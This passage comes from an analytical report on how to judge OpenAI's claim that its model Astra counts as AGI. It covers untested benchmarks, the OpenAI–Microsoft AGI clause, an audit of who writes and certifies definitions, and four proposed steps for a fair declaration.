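**OpenAI's Charter.** This verdict is open to challenge because the Charter doesn't define "most". Someone who counts only text-based office work could argue that Astra might already pass, since GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of comparisons on such tasks. But that score isn't Astra's, and the Charter doesn't limit "economically valuable work" to offices. Astra's results don't cover nursing, cleaning or construction, and within digital work it fell short of the professional on almost four-fifths of the freelance projects. Different results on a broad, representative set of jobs could overturn the verdict, but anyone who claims that Astra passes would have to produce them.

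The table leaves out the more permissive views of Chen and colleagues and of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who think earlier language models already qualified. On either view, Brockman and Huang were right that AGI exists but wrong to connect its arrival with Astra.

### Missing data and different thresholds

Five of the eight rows are marked "not tested". For most of them, a few weeks of work could replace an argument with a test result. A team could repeat Jones and Bergen's Turing test with Astra and about 300 participants. Graders could run Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery. It would be particularly useful to know whether Astra scores above zero for storing long-term memories, and whether the graders would allow it to keep notes.

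Everyone accepts both ARC-AGI-3 scores, but people disagree about whether memory features supplied by the developer are part of the system. More data wouldn't settle that disagreement, or reconcile Marcus's list of ten tasks, which an ordinary adult would fail, with the view that an ordinary adult is the right comparison.

One disputed question is whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning after its training. When the Stratechery interviewer suggested that it might, Brockman replied that it was a detail whether the memory sat inside the model or in a scratchpad, as long as the system learned from its users and adapted to their needs. This is a coherent standard based on what the system does, and accepting a scratchpad is a choice about where to set the threshold. Whether Astra's scratchpad is good enough to meet that threshold is a factual question that requires testing its adaptation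 over weeks or months, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't do.

Asking each person what result would change their mind is a practical way to separate the two kinds of dispute. Walsh would have to retract if a long search found nothing that eight-year-olds can do and Astra can't. A perfect score on every test in the table would not convince Bach. Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that no definition or measure of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra against, so she would need a better definition before new scores could change her mind.

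Walsh could be right even if Astra passed every test in the table, because none of them involves an open search for failures like the one in Shane Legg's test for "minimal AGI".

### Who should decide

No public authority judged the claim. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government review Brockman cited is voluntary and doesn't amount to clearance for release, and that Europe has no check before release. That left the judging to people and organisations with an interest in the answer. OpenAI sells the model, Nvidia sells the chips, Forrester sells advice about AI, and Marcus has a bet and a public reputation at stake.

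#### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The best-documented attempt to settle who decides whether a system is AGI is the clause in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, which first invested in the company in 2019, because money depended on the decision. In its published account of its structure, OpenAI said that its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by its own decision. The board had a duty to OpenAI's mission, but that didn't make it neutral between the two companies.

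In December 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition of AGI, which would be met when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it also depends on prices, rivals and how much a company spends on research. A company with a brilliant system could stay below the figure for years by cutting its prices. The reported wording also left room for dispute, because judging whether systems are *able to* generate that profit requires a forecast, and accounts record only what they have already earned.

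The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Several rights depended on the panel:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or 2030, whichever came first.
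- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even if AGI arrived sooner.

The panel removed the obvious conflict of interest, and the fixed dates limited how much either company could lose from a wrong verdict. But the announcement named neither the panel's members nor the test they would apply. Without a set threshold, even an impartial panel would have to choose its own, and since the two companies wanted opposite answers, the choice of members could have decided the outcome.

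By the time Astra launched, AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as Spyglass noted, so OpenAI risked less by declaring it. Brockman's remark in September 2026 committed the company to nothing. Under the 2025 terms, it could have started a formal process in which Microsoft had good reason to object.

#### An audit of definitions

Aguilera Briones proposed a way to examine this kind of problem before adopting a definition. The framework, published in 2026, has two parts. One scores a definition on five criteria for its fitness to settle public disputes. The scores are ordinal, so they rank definitions without measuring how far apart they are. The other is an audit with five questions:

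1. Who wrote the definition?
2. Who gains from a particular verdict?
3. Who certifies that a system meets it?
4. Can outsiders verify the result?
5. Who may revise it?

The intended user is a "definition-taker", such as a government that must decide whether to rely on a definition written by a company or foreign laboratory. Aguilera Briones tried the scoring on published definitions that were precise enough to show what they measure, and grouped them by what they count as an achievement, such as performing a task, replacing a worker or learning efficiently. Aguilera Briones did not score contract clauses and companies' safety thresholds, leaving them for the audit alone, because they take effect by agreement or decree whether or not they describe intelligence well.

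Applied to thresholds from the Astra case, four of the audit's questions give roughly these answers.

| Threshold | Author | Interest in the verdict | Certifier | Who may revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI | gains from a yes | none named | OpenAI |
| Forrester's lowest stage | Forrester | sells advice about AI | Forrester | Forrester |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | wants its tests to stay useful | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |
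| Marcus–Brundage tasks | the two bettors | opposite stakes | a panel of judges | both bettors together |
| 2025 Microsoft clause | OpenAI and Microsoft | opposite stakes | an independent panel | both companies together |

The entries also differ in whether outsiders can verify the result. ARC Prize publishes its testing software and policy, so others can inspect the method, though the games behind Astra's headline scores are secret. Nobody can repeat Forrester's judgment, because it rests on phrases such as "just barely" over a threshold. The bet and the contract show that people with opposite stakes can write a fairer rule together than either side would alone, though only the bet also had published tasks.

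One author did all the scoring in Aguilera Briones's paper, so the scores deserve less confidence than the five questions. The paper says its audit still needs independent use and a comparison between scorers, and the audit would itself do poorly on certification. The questions don't depend on the scores, though, and anyone can answer them for a new definition in an afternoon.

The paper also predicted that better evidence about capability would not end the disagreement by itself, because people who use rival definitions value different achievements. This prediction fits the reaction to Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which left people as divided as before, but it fits less well where the evidence was missing.

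### Steps for a fair declaration

A company that wants to declare human-level intelligence could avoid most of these disputes with four steps.

**1. The threshold should be published before anyone sees the results.** It should specify the reference group, tasks, coverage, aggregation rule, conditions and height. OpenAI, for example, could turn part of its Charter into a testable claim that its system does at least as well as the professional on more than half of a large, random sample of digital projects. With 240 projects, the margin of error is about six and a half percentage points, so the system would have to match or beat the professional on at least 136 to show that its true success rate is above one half. Astra's 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index corresponds to 50 of 240 projects. The claim should state that it covers only digital projects like those in the sample.

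**2. A fixed version.** The declaration should identify the model, its reasoning setting, its harness and the edition of each test. Live Science reports that an advance draft for journalists put Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 at 98.6%, while the published page said 99.9%. ARC Prize's results show that 98.6% came from the "max" reasoning setting and 99.9% from "high". Both scores are excellent, but choosing the best of six settings after seeing the results slightly overstates the model's performance. OpenAI also changed Astra's reported rate of false statements from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University criticised such revisions and suspected repeated testing under slightly different conditions to find the best score.

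Tests also change. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave Astra 61 on its general index at launch, level with Sol and behind two competitors' models. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* introduced a new edition on 7 September, on which Astra scored 53 and shared first place. Astra would have met a threshold of "at least 60 on the index" one week and missed it the next.

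**3. The judge should be independent.** The judge's pay shouldn't depend on the verdict. Two parties with opposite interests can each choose one member of a panel, and those two members can choose a third. The panel should have the same access as the developer's favoured testers and enough time to look for failures. Marcus complained that enthusiasts got an early look at Astra and sceptics didn't. Including sceptics makes a positive verdict more credible, because they have the strongest motive to find what the system can't do. The panel should publish the failures it finds along with the score.

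**4. State what would reverse the verdict.** The company could promise to withdraw the label if the success rate falls below the threshold on a fresh sample of tasks, if auditors find that the model cheated or had already seen the questions, or if outsiders find that the system fails more ordinary tasks than a typical adult would. It should set a period for challenges, say six months, and announce any withdrawal as prominently as it announced the success. Critics should likewise say which result would lead them to accept the label. Marcus and Brundage did this in their bet, but Brockman and Huang named no result that would have made them retract their statements.
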